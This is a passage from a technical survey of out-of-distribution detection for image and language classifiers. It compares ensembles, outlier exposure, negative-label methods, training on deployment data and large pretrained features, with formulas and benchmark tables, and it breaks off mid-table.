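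Kirsch suggests that a wide network may itself act like an ensemble by averaging many internal parts, so that an ensemble of wide networks behaves like an ensemble of ensembles. In small networks trained on MNIST, disagreement shrank with width on both ID and OOD inputs, while accuracy stayed the same. The inputs kept their ranking, and detection of clothing images improved slightly. A collapse in epistemic uncertainty is therefore a problem for anyone who uses its value to measure ignorance, but not necessarily for OOD detection.

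Kirsch presents the internal averaging as a hypothesis and allows for other explanations. Kirsch split large vision networks into smaller sub-models and recovered some of the missing disagreement, which supports the hypothesis. Width alone can't explain the loss of disagreement, since the infinitely wide Bayesian networks of D'Angelo and Henning remain uncertain.

The collapse seems to differ in graph neural networks, which process data made up of nodes and links. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that independently trained members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. Their epistemic uncertainty was smaller than is usual for other kinds of network, even with standard architectures and datasets. An ensemble like this offers little over a single network, because its members agree on most inputs, even when they are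 wrong.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the two situations. It defines a model's epistemic loss as the part of its prediction error that more data or a larger model could remove. Some of this loss is visible as disagreement between models, and averaging several models removes it. The rest is invisible because the models share it. As language models grow, they disagree less, but the visible part shrinks more slowly than the total, so disagreement becomes a more complete measure of the epistemic loss that remains. These results concern text prediction, and a detector would also need models to disagree more on unfamiliar text than on familiar text.

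## The view that detectors should be trained on outliers

An ensemble flags an unfamiliar input only if its members disagree about it, and ordinary training does nothing to make them disagree. A more direct remedy is to train the classifier on outliers. If a cat-dog classifier is confident about airplanes because it was trained only on cats and dogs, a developer can collect images of other things and train it to be uncertain about them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed this in 2018 and called it outlier exposure. The developer doesn't know which outliers will turn up in use, so they train on a stand-in, usually a large and varied collection of photographs.

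Supporters can also argue that every detector depends on some assumption about what outliers look like. A score based on the ID density alone implicitly treats them as uniform noise, and photographs are surely a better guess.

### What the classifier learns

For K classes, outlier exposure minimizes

L = average over ID examples of [−log p(y | x)] + α · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x)]

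The first term is the usual training loss. The second, weighted by α, is smallest when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K.

To find the best possible classifier under this loss, consider a single input x that could be either an ID example or a training outlier. Let q(x) be the share of the total weight at x that comes from ID data:

q(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + α p_out(x))

A fraction q(x) of the weight pulls the prediction toward the ID labels, and the rest pulls it toward equal probabilities. The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the weighted average of these targets, so

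p*(k | x) = q(x) · p_ID(k | x) + (1 − q(x)) · 1/K

Bitterwolf and colleagues prove this result. It has the same form as the cautious rule that Liu, Padhy and colleagues derived for a model whose OOD labels could be anything. That rule requires the probability that an input is ID, and Liu, Padhy and colleagues used distance from the training data in its place. Outlier exposure learns the probability from examples, but "OOD" then means "resembling the training outliers".

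If m(x) is the highest ID class probability, the MSP of the ideal classifier is

MSP(x) = 1/K + q(x) · (m(x) − 1/K)

Suppose an ordinary cat-dog classifier gives an airplane a 0.98 probability of being a dog. If airplanes resemble the training outliers, so that q is 0.02, outlier exposure lowers that probability to about 0.51. If q is 0.99 for an ordinary photograph of a dog, its probability stays at about 0.98.

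Li and colleagues object that the classifier is still misspecified, because it can output only ID classes. The formula weakens this objection, since q is exactly what a detector needs if future outliers resemble the training ones. But the score still depends on both q and uncertainty about the label. An ID photograph that contains both a cat and a dog has m = 0.5, so its MSP is 0.5 whatever q is. The detector would flag this photograph before the airplane.

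Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, defend label uncertainty as a signal for one kind of outlier, an input with no well-defined label. They start from how people build datasets. Several annotators label each image, and the image enters the dataset only if they all agree. Annotators who have to call a radio either a cat or a dog can only pick at random, so they will probably disagree. If S annotators choose independently with the classifier's probabilities, the chance of disagreement is

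1 − Σₖ p(k | x)^S

With ten annotators, the probability that they don't all agree is 0.998 when two labels are equally likely and 0.096 when one label has a probability of 0.99. The formula gives outliers a likelihood, so a Bayesian network can learn from them as it does from ordinary data. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and shrunken ImageNet images as outliers, this method reached an AUROC of 0.973 on SVHN, compared with 0.933 for ordinary outlier exposure and 0.904 for a Bayesian network trained without outliers.

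The argument depends on careful curation, and ImageNet's curators let in many photographs with objects from several classes.

### An added class for everything else

A classifier can avoid this confusion if it has an extra class, "none of these". The developer gives all training outliers this label and trains in the usual way. At the optimum, the extra class has probability 1 − q(x) and each ID class k has probability q(x) · p_ID(k | x). The detector can then use q(x) alone and ignore whether the photograph shows a cat or a dog. It can also use the highest ID class probability, q(x) · m(x), which separates the examples above. The photograph with both animals scores 0.495 if its q is 0.99, and the airplane scores 0.02.

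Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these methods using CIFAR-10 as ID data and OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, as training outliers. The first column of the table shows results on OpenImages photographs held out from training.

| FPR@95 (%) | OpenImages | SVHN | Celebrity faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 63.7 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 60.4 |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 3.5 | 9.6 | 0.5 | 54.1 |
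| Added class, q alone | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 72.0 |
| Added class, highest ID class | 1.7 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 55.2 |

Training on outliers nearly solved several far-OOD problems, including some whose images look nothing like most of OpenImages. It helped much less on CIFAR-100, where q alone did worse than a classifier trained without outliers, even though q was the best score on new images from OpenImages. Including the label confidence slightly lowers accuracy on familiar outliers but gives some protection against others, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend q(x) · m(x) as the safest choice when the outliers are unknown.

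The results were worse still for the reverse problem, with CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data. The ordinary classifier accepted 80.6% of the OOD images, and outlier exposure accepted 84.6%. An output trained only to tell CIFAR-100 from OpenImages accepted 95.3%, which is no better than guessing. It had probably learned what CIFAR images look like in general, which helps distinguish them from OpenImages but not from another CIFAR dataset.

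Outliers can also improve the features. Bitterwolf and colleagues gave a network separate outputs for classifying inputs and for telling ID inputs from outliers, with all earlier layers shared. The class outputs were never trained directly on outliers, but their average FPR@95 on CIFAR-10 fell from 53.0% to 29.3%. The shared layers had evidently kept information that classification alone didn't require. On CIFAR-100, the average fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%.

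### The cost for shifted inputs

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure. Their outliers came from TIN-597, a set of small natural photographs. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their semantic-shift datasets but not on the handwritten digits of MNIST, probably because digits differ so much from natural photographs.

Outlier exposure also made the network worse at classifying images with familiar classes but a different look, including CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points. If a foggy photograph of a truck resembles the outliers more than the clear trucks used in training, its q is low and the class probabilities are nearly equal. In theory, "truck" still has the highest probability, since adding the same amount to every class doesn't change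 their order. In a real network, however, small errors can easily change which class ranks highest when the probabilities are so close.

Accuracy on ordinary ID images also fell in their experiment, but training on outliers doesn't always cause this. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Bitterwolf and colleagues, accuracy was 95.2% without outliers, 95.1% with outlier exposure and 95.2% with an added class. They didn't test foggy or noisy images, where the more serious drop in accuracy may still have occurred.

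An added class for outliers can miss those that don't resemble its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else, and tested it on the remaining classes of CIFAR-100. The added class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but missed hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Two outlier classes are very few, and adding other animals would presumably catch more hamsters, but the developer would need to know that animals were the likely outliers.

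### Outliers described in words

With a vision-language model, a developer can name outliers instead of collecting pictures of them. CLIP, the best-known example, learned from images paired with text. It turns an image into a vector h and a label into a vector e, and a high cosine similarity between the two means that the label suits the image. To classify an image, the developer only has to list the class names and choose the one whose e is most similar to h.

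Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add thousands of names for things outside the ID classes. Their method, NegLabel, takes candidate nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and compares each with all the ID labels. It keeps the 10,000 words farthest from the ID labels. The distance for each word is the 5th percentile of its distances to those labels, so that a single odd ID label can't rule a word out. With ID label vectors eᵢ and negative label vectors nⱼ, the score is

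S(x) = Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) / [Σᵢ exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(cos(h, nⱼ)/τ)]

This is the share of the total probability that goes to ID labels, and a low share suggests that the image is OOD. The constant τ magnifies small differences, which is necessary because CLIP's similarities are typically about 0.3 for a matching label and 0.1 for a wrong one.

Suppose an image of an airplane has a similarity of 0.10 to "cat", 0.12 to "dog" and 0.30 to "airplane", and τ is 0.01. With only the two ID labels, the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.88. Adding "airplane" as a negative label reduces the ID labels' total probability to about 0.00000002. NegLabel works like an added class split into 10,000 named parts, without further training. Because the score adds up all the ID labels, confusion between two ID classes, such as similar breeds of dog, does little harm.

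The list of negative labels need not include the exact word for an outlier. Jiang and colleagues explain this with a simplified score that counts how many negative labels match an image. If each label matches independently, with probability p₁ for ID images and a higher probability p₂ for OOD images, the count separates the two groups better as the list grows. With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.012, for example, a thousand labels give an AUROC of about 0.67 and ten thousand give 0.91. Real labels are not independent, since an image that matches "stool" probably matches "chair" too, so adding labels helps less than it does in this example. Adding labels also increases the risk of accidental matches with ID images, which the method limits by dividing the labels into groups and averaging the groups' scores.

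NegLabel with CLIP reached an AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR@95 of 25.4% on a standard benchmark with ImageNet-1k as ID data, without training on any ImageNet images. It is likely to be weakest on near-OOD inputs, because it discards the words closest to the ID labels to avoid false alarms, and these often include the names of near-OOD classes. For a classifier of cats and dogs, "fox" is a more useful negative label than "airplane" but is also more likely to be discarded. *NegAS* (2026) extends the approach to systems that locate objects in an image. It uses a language model to propose negative labels, then compares them with the ID labels, as NegLabel does.

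### Whether one set of outliers teaches about another

The strongest results for outlier exposure come from small images. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 random images as outliers. This raised the average AUROC of MSP over six OOD datasets from 0.934 to 0.986. The paper then used a ResNet-50 on larger images, with two other sources of outliers, Places (photographs of scenes) and YFCC15M (about 15 million images from the web). The table gives AUROCs for detecting unseen classes with the highest logit, in the easier version of each test.

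| AUROC | Unseen ImageNet classes | Unseen bird species |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.803 | 0.883 |
| Outlier exposure with Places | 0.824 | 0.792 |
| Outlier exposure with YFCC15M | 0.794 | 0.752 |

Using scenes as training outliers slightly improved detection on ImageNet but made new bird species harder to detect. A bird classifier can satisfy the outlier term by learning to tell a bird from a street, which doesn't help it tell one species from another. The larger and more varied collection did worse in both tests. It may have contained many in-distribution objects, which would train the classifier to make uncertain predictions for its own classes.

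*Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* also measured how close the training outliers were to the test outliers in the network's features. Detection got worse as this distance grew, for both small and large images. The success on CIFAR-10 therefore depended largely on the random images happening to be similar to the test datasets. Even the CIFAR-10 results were worse when YFCC15M replaced those images.

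*Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* measures more precisely how much of a detector's gain carries over to new OOD datasets. It bears on outlier exposure only indirectly, because it fits detectors to the features of finished networks and doesn't retrain the networks on outliers. It uses "inflation" for the part of the gain that disappears when the test images come from an OOD dataset not used in the fit. For the linear fit described earlier, inflation was most of the gain on ImageNet and exceeded the gain on CIFAR-100.

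Ordinary overfitting doesn't explain this. With 13 summary measures as input, the work increased the number of fitted parameters from 13 to 540,000, and inflation rose by only 1.6 points. Whether the detector could tell which ID classes an input resembled mattered more. The work tested this by fitting two detectors to the distances from each input to all the class centers. One received the distances in class order and could learn, for example, that wildlife photographs fall near the animal classes. The other received the same distances sorted from nearest to farthest, which hides which class each distance belongs to.

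| Inflation (points of AUROC) | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Distances in class order | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| Distances sorted by size | 3.1 | 6.8 |

A detector can therefore learn something general from outliers if its inputs don't let it learn where particular outliers lie. In the safest case, a designer uses one OOD dataset to choose a single constant in an otherwise fixed score, and the work found practically no inflation from this. Inflation also shrank as the fit included more OOD datasets, and it was still shrinking at the largest number available. This favors outlier exposure with very diverse outliers, although the YFCC15M results show that a larger collection isn't necessarily better.

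### Learning from the inputs a system receives

These failures come from a mismatch between training outliers and real ones. Li and colleagues accept that adding an "anything else" class is the most natural way to fix a classifier when the examples in that class are representative of the outliers it will meet. If the same few foreign objects keep appearing on a factory's conveyor belt, the factory could probably collect examples of them for training. This is harder for self-driving cars, because each surprise on the road may be different from the last.

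Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, propose using the inputs that a deployed classifier already receives. These inputs have no labels and are mostly ID, but they include the real outliers. If a share π of them is OOD, their distribution is

p_wild(x) = (1 − π) p_in(x) + π p_out(x)

Dividing by the ID density shows why such a mixture is useful:

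p_wild(x) / p_in(x) = (1 − π) + π · p_out(x) / p_in(x)

The right side increases with the likelihood ratio, which defines the best detector. An ideal classifier trained to tell deployment inputs from the original training data would therefore rank inputs in the best possible order, even if nobody knew π or had labelled any outliers. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, because they apply to designers who have only ID data.

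WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, uses the mixture somewhat differently. It accepts as few deployment inputs as possible while keeping false alarms on labelled ID data below a chosen limit and classification accuracy near its original level. In the earlier example, ID inputs follow N(0,1) and OOD inputs follow either N(2,1) or N(−2,1). Suppose the true OOD distribution is N(2,1) and a tenth of deployment inputs are OOD. Flagging values above 1.645 or below −1.645 would each raise false alarms on 5% of ID inputs. The first rule accepts 89.1% of deployment inputs and the second 95.5%, so WOODS would choose the first, which flags the side the outliers are on. This removes the error from not knowing the OOD distribution, but 36% of outliers still pass because the distributions overlap.

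Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove, for two classes and under mild conditions, that a smoothed version of the miss rate approaches its lowest attainable value. Their bound on the remaining gap is proportional to 1/π, where π is the fraction of outliers in the data. Since sampling error typically shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, outliers that are ten times rarer require about a hundred times as much data for the same guarantee. The proof also requires a limit on the complexity of the set of rules the detector can learn. Standard complexity measures are uninformative for large networks, and the argument that training keeps these networks simple enough is partly conjecture.

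Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, first try to pick the outliers out of the mixture. Their method, SAL, treats the classifier's top label for each deployment input as correct and computes the gradient, which describes how the weights would have to change to fit that label better. It subtracts the average gradient of the ID training data and finds the direction v in which the results are largest overall. The filtering score is

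τ(x) = [(gradient at x − average ID gradient) · v]²

Inputs that score above a threshold, such as one that 95% of ID examples fall below, become candidate outliers. SAL then trains a detector to separate the candidates from the labelled ID data.

Their theorems bound the errors of both steps. With enough data and a classifier that is nearly perfect on ID inputs, the filter rarely removes ID inputs. It also misses few outliers if the mixture differs enough from the ID data. This difference, measured by ζ, must exceed roughly √π when the ID error is close to zero. Under these conditions, the final detector is close to the best one in its family. The condition on ζ is again an assumption about the outliers. If a dog produces nearly the same activations as a cat, its gradient will be similar too, and the filter may miss it.

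Du and colleagues tested these methods with CIFAR-100 as ID data and a mixture in which 10% of the images were OOD. Among the methods that did not use deployment data, the best was ASH, which removes most of a network's activations before computing a score.

| FPR@95 (%) | SVHN | Places365 | Textures | Average of five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, ID data only | 84.6 | 82.8 | 83.3 | 79.9 |
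| ASH, ID data only | 21.4 | 68.4 | 40.9 | 42.8 |
| Outlier exposure on the mixture | 1.6 | 60.2 | 27.9 | 18.9 |
| WOODS | 0.1 | 29.6 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| SAL | 0.1 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

Outlier exposure did surprisingly well, considering that 90% of the images it treated as outliers were ID. SAL did much better even though its filter was far from perfect. With Textures in the mixture, the filter missed 30% of the outliers and wrongly removed 3.7% of the ID images.

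In these tests, the outliers in the mixture came from the same dataset as the test outliers, so by the standard of *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, the scores may partly reflect recognition of that dataset. This is less of a fault here than in a general-purpose detector, because a deployed system may well keep receiving the same kinds of outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues call this the stationary case and treat changing outliers as a separate problem.

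The mixture formula also assumes that the ID part stays the same. If a hospital replaces its scanner, every new scan differs from the training data, and a detector trained this way may learn to flag the new scanner instead of new diseases. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for a classifier of plant diseases, considers WOODS the method that makes the most realistic assumptions about the data, of those it tests. But the paper's simulated deployment data were about half plant images and half images from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1k. Such outliers are common and probably easy to spot, unlike a new plant disease.

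Rare outliers are the hardest case for all these methods. If one patient in 10,000 has an unknown disease, the first 10,000 scans will contain about one example of it, and the system will probably give that patient a diagnosis before any detector can learn from the scan.

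## The view that larger pretrained models remove the error

Training on outliers requires examples of them, or at least their names, and a designer often has neither. Pretraining instead trains a network on a large and varied collection of data before anyone decides which classes count as in-distribution, and the network is trained on the task at hand only later. A classifier trained from scratch on cats and dogs doesn't need features that respond to wings, but a network pretrained on photographs of many kinds of objects does, and it may keep them when a developer turns it into a cat-dog classifier. An airplane then produces unusual features, which a distance score can flag. On this view, the missing features that Li and colleagues describe result from narrow training, and larger models with broader training will supply them.

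Early evidence for this view came from *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021). The paper used CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a near-OOD problem on which the best earlier AUROC was 0.85. Vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21k, the larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, reached 0.96. On a genomics benchmark, transformers with unsupervised pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77.

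Giving the detector one outlier image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 0.987, and ten from each raised it to 0.995. The first result used only ten images in total, too few to teach a large network much about what trucks and frogs look like, so its features must already have held most of the information. About two-thirds of the remaining error came from a lack of information about which differences mattered.

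### Frozen features and no labels

Fort and colleagues argued that fine-tuning the whole network on labelled ID data was important for near-OOD detection. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested whether newer networks still need this fine-tuning. They left the pretrained weights unchanged and fitted detectors to the features of ID data without class labels. They tested 59 pairs of network and task, 51 in vision and 8 in language.

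They compared two detectors. The simpler one is a Mahalanobis score with a single center, based on the mean and covariance of all the ID features together. The other detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the ID features. This model estimates s(z), the gradient of the log density at a feature vector z after a little noise has blurred the distribution. ReSCOPED then computes

T(z) = ‖s(z)‖² / κ(z)

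where κ(z) measures the curvature of the log density. An input looks OOD if its T is rare among ID inputs, whether it is too high or too low.

If the features were d independent N(0,1) variables, s(z) would be −z and κ(z) would be d, so T(z) would equal ‖z‖²/d, which is the Mahalanobis score divided by d. When d is large, this value is close to 1 for nearly every sample, but it is 0 at the origin. ReSCOPED is therefore a typicality test applied to features instead of pixels. Real features have a more complicated distribution, and ReSCOPED can capture local structure that a single mean and covariance miss.

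With DINOv3-L, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images, ReSCOPED reached an AUROC of 0.943 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. This is close to the 0.96 that Fort and colleagues reached, and ReSCOPED used no labels or fine-tuning. Barkley and colleagues also tested three sizes of DINOv3 on other pairs of datasets. ImageNet-200 contains 200 of ImageNet's classes, and SSB-hard and NINCO are two collections of near-OOD images. Each cell gives the Mahalanobis result first and the ReSCOPED result second.

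| AUROC, ID against OOD | DINOv3-S | DINOv3-B | DINOv3-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.864 / 0.864 | 0.923 / 0.919 | 0.970 / 0.969 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.997 / 0.994 | 0.990 / 0.968 | 0.983 / 0.969 |
| ImageNet-200 against SSB-hard | 0.714 / 0.617 | 0.795 / 0.829 | 0.865 / 0.855 |
| ImageNet-200 against NINCO | 0.700 / 0.612 | 0.800 / 0.838 | 0.908 / 0.910 |

Near-OOD detection improved a lot with network size. On the two ImageNet-200 tests, the average gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 to 0.037 and then to 0.005. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as the features improve. But on SVHN, a far-OOD set of house numbers, both detectors did slightly worse with the largest network than with the smallest.

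Two detectors can also agree because they miss the same inputs. Barkley and colleagues didn't train an oracle, so their results don't show how much information both detectors left unused. The remaining error is larger than it looks from the AUROCs. If the ID and OOD scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.865 would correspond to an FPR@95 of about 53%, and 0.908 to about 41%.

One result makes it easier to choose settings without OOD data. ReSCOPED needs a noise level, because with too little noise it reacts to trivial variation, and with too much it loses the differences that matter. Barkley and colleagues chose a level using images of house numbers and celebrity faces and kept it for every other task. That level lay within a broad range that worked well for both images and text, so it did not need to match the outliers.

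The language results are less uniform. CLINC150 contains requests to a digital assistant, and its OOD examples are requests outside the supported types. In the SST test, the ID data are sentences from film reviews and the OOD data come from other collections of text. The networks are BERT, an older language model, and the newer Qwen3 with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters.

| AUROC | CLINC150 | SST |
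|---|---|---|
| BERT, Mahalanobis | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| BERT, ReSCOPED | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| BERT after further training, best variant | 0.821 | 0.981 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, Mahalanobis | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, ReSCOPED | 0.856 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-4B, Mahalanobis | 0.903 | 0.951 |
| Qwen3-4B, ReSCOPED | 0.900 | 0.949 |

Qwen3-4B clearly beat every version of BERT on CLINC150. On SST, which BERT already handled well, BERT with the simple Mahalanobis score still beat the much larger Qwen3-4B. The two detectors again converged.

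ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt for Qwen3-4B, so it could run before the model starts to answer. Its scores are unstable for the first few words of a prompt and become more reliable with more text.

### The error left in a very large network

Li and colleagues repeated their analysis of indistinguishable and irrelevant features on twelve networks. These ranged in size from a ResNet-18 to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which has about 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on images from across the internet. With ImageNet-1k as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data, the oracle's error shrank very slowly as the networks grew, and it was still over 5% for ViT-G/14.

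For each network, Li and colleagues took the best of six usable detectors, which included Mahalanobis, MSP, energy and ViM, and it consistently did worse than the oracle. Choosing the principal components using the OOD data closed much of the gap. On iNaturalist and Textures, this choice also beat the best usable detector by a wide margin.

Their results for MSP give an idea of the pace:

| FPR@95 of MSP (%) | ImageNet-OOD | iNaturalist | Textures |
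|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2 | 73.9 | 71.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4 | 70.3 | 66.2 |
| DINOv2 ViT-G/14 | 56.2 | 44.8 | 48.0 |

ViT-G/14 has nearly a hundred times as many parameters as ResNet-18 and was trained on far more data, yet MSP made only about a third fewer errors on ImageNet-OOD with ViT-G/14 than with ResNet-18. The largest logit did better than MSP on ViT-G/14 but still accepted 44.8% of the OOD images.

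The 5% figure is a rough estimate, because using a linear oracle on one layer can make it too high or too low. It also describes only one network, and a later one may do better.

These findings are compatible with those of Barkley and colleagues, because ordinary detectors can converge when applied to a strong network and still all lack the oracle's information about the outliers.

### When pretraining includes the "unseen" classes

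Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks, covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining. For networks with low or moderate accuracy on ImageNet-1k, the AUROC of MSP rose roughly in line with accuracy. Above about 75%, networks with nearly the same accuracy differed widely in how well they detected ImageNet-OOD. The best had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k, and their AUROC jumped although their accuracy hardly changed.

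The images in ImageNet-OOD come from ImageNet-21k, so networks pretrained on that dataset had already seen labelled examples of classes that the benchmark treats as unseen. They had to learn features that distinguish these classes from similar ones, and fine-tuning on a thousand classes evidently didn't erase all of those features. This resembles outlier exposure with a label for every kind of outlier, except that the training happens before anyone has defined the ID classes.

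The same problem affects the result that started this line of work. Fort and colleagues used a network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which includes cats, dogs, trucks and airplanes, so its training data probably covered the CIFAR-10 classes in their experiment. DINOv3 was trained without labels, but its 1.7 billion training images must include many cats and trucks.

The tables in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* allow a rough check of whether labels for the OOD classes help. EVA02-L trained on the labels of ImageNet-21k, while DINOv3-7B learned its features without labels and then received a linear classifier for ImageNet-1k. With the best of 21 detectors for each, their FPR@95 was nearly equal on NINCO, at 16.9% and 18.1%, but on ImageNet-OOD it was 18.8% for EVA02-L and 38.4% for DINOv3-7B. One would expect this pattern if labels for the OOD classes had helped EVA02-L. However, the two networks differ in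 other ways, and some other networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k did much worse than EVA02-L on ImageNet-OOD.

Whether such exposure is a flaw depends on what the detector is for. Apart from dogs, an app that names dog breeds will mostly be given images of cats, foxes and other things that pretraining covered, so its users get the full benefit. A disease that nobody has described is in no pretraining collection, so a high score on familiar classes is little evidence of how well the same network would detect it.

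### Better classifiers are not always better detectors

Large pretrained networks are usually more accurate on their ID classes, so higher accuracy might explain their gains in OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* offers a test, because its 56 ResNet-50s were all trained on ImageNet-1k and differ mainly in their training recipes. Its eight OOD sets range from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images.

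Among networks with up to 76.19% accuracy, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, more accurate networks tended to be better at detection, with a rank correlation of 0.38 (1 would mean identical orderings). Above that level, the correlation was −0.082. The paper describes a rise followed by a fall, but a correlation this close to zero mainly means that accuracy no longer predicted detection performance. The rise also depends largely on an unusual group of networks that were trained to resist adversarial examples at the expense of accuracy.

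Particular training recipes mattered much more than this average suggests. AugMix, which trains a network on blends of several distorted copies of the same photograph, gave an accuracy of 77.6% and an average AUROC of 0.897. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes their labels to match, gave a higher accuracy of 78.6% but an average AUROC of only 0.797. *One Model, Many Behaviors* links aggressive forms of regularization, including CutMix, to compressed features. CutMix also narrows the range of the top logits.

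The loss also depended on the detector. Beyond the original accuracy, performance fell markedly for SCALE and for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations, but hardly at all for GRAM. The category of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, more than any other factor.

These experiments suggest that a pretrained network's advantage comes from its broader training and not simply from its accuracy, though they don't test pretraining directly because every network saw the same images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* reports a similar finding for networks pretrained on images paired with text. Training some of these networks on about 12,000 ImageNet classes before fine-tuning lowered the FPR@95 on the new benchmark by 3.4 points but changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

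### Unknown classes inside ImageNet

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* built its benchmark from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had re-examined all 50,000 images in the ImageNet-1k validation set and left 2,597 without a class. Its annotators marked 2,123 of these as uncertain and 474 as showing no ImageNet-1k class.

Two annotators then independently judged each of the 2,597 images. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search and the original label. They also compared the image with the ID classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and with classes that people often confuse with the original one. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and all three had to agree on a verdict. An image counted as OOD only if it showed an identifiable object outside the thousand classes and nothing that belonged to them.

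In total, 655 images qualified, covering 522 different concepts. Another 962 contained an ImageNet-1k class, and 980 remained ambiguous. The new annotators also found a valid in-distribution object in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside the ImageNet-1k classes.

More than half of the 655 images show something very close to the class on their original label. A tayra, a relative of the weasel, was labelled "weasel", and a concert tuba was labelled "French horn". Other mistakes were stranger, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

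The full comparison covers 30 classifiers with between 5 million and 6.7 billion parameters. With the best of 21 detectors for each classifier, FPR@95 ranged from 82.9% down to 64.4% (DINOv3-7B). The average was 79.0% for networks trained only on ImageNet-1k and 73.7% for those pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k lowered the rate in all seven matched pairs, by 4.7 points on average. With 655 images, sampling error can be almost 4 points in either direction, so EVA02-L, at 65.0%, is effectively tied with DINOv3-7B.

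None of these 655 images is OOD if the term means "drawn from a different distribution", because they reached the validation set through the same process as every other image in it. They are OOD only in their labels, which is useful for testing because a detector gets little help from differences in camera, resolution or style and has to recognise the object.

It also makes the errors harder to interpret. ImageNet's training images went through much the same process, so some of them are presumably tayras labelled "weasel". A classifier that confidently labels a tayra "weasel" may therefore be reproducing its training labels, and the Mahalanobis center for weasels may include a few tayras. Mislabelled training images can't explain all of the errors, however, because vision-language models not trained specifically on ImageNet make them too.

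### Giving the model the right names

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also tested eight vision-language models, first with scores based only on the names of the ID classes and then with NegLabel, which adds other names. The table gives the average for the eight models and the result for SigLIP2-g, the strongest of them.

| FPR@95 (%) | Average of eight models | SigLIP2-g |
|---|---|---|
| ID names only, best of seven scores | 77.8 | 71.8 |
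| With 5,000 words from WordNet | 74.6 | 68.9 |
| With close relatives of each class, listed by GPT-5.4 | 58.6 | 51.3 |
| With both lists | 58.8 | 51.2 |
| With the true names of the 522 OOD concepts | 13.8 | 6.0 |

The WordNet list leaves out words close to the ID names, so it is unlikely to include "tayra". For the other list, GPT-5.4 named 20 things easy to confuse with each ID class, about 19,600 in all. Using this list removed far more errors, but SigLIP2-g still accepted just over half of the OOD images. No usable combination of model and detector in the study accepted less than 51% of them.

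With the same image features and the outliers' names, SigLIP2-g missed only 6% (last row). The 51% is therefore not a limit of the features, and the other 45 points came from not knowing the names. The last row is not a usable detector, because it requires knowing those names in advance.

A language model can supply only plausible guesses about the outliers, and a list suited to one kind of outlier can be poor for another. On a set of plant photographs from iNaturalist, the WordNet words gave an average FPR@95 of 1.2%, the close relatives gave 40.4%, and the combined list gave 5.2%. Over 13 older OOD sets, the combined list averaged 46.8%, barely better than WordNet alone at 47.2%. On the new benchmark, adding more close relatives stopped helping, and the average rose to 60.9% when the list included every name from ten rounds of prompting, about 74 per class.

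### A floor, a slow decline or harder tests

Whether larger pretrained models remove the error depends heavily on the test. The table below compares a ResNet-50 with EVA02-L, which has about twelve times as many parameters and much broader pretraining. Each figure is for the best of 21 detectors, and the last column gives the share of the ResNet-50's misses that EVA02-L eliminated.

| FPR@95 (%) | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | Misses eliminated |
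|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 31.4 | 1.2 | 96% |
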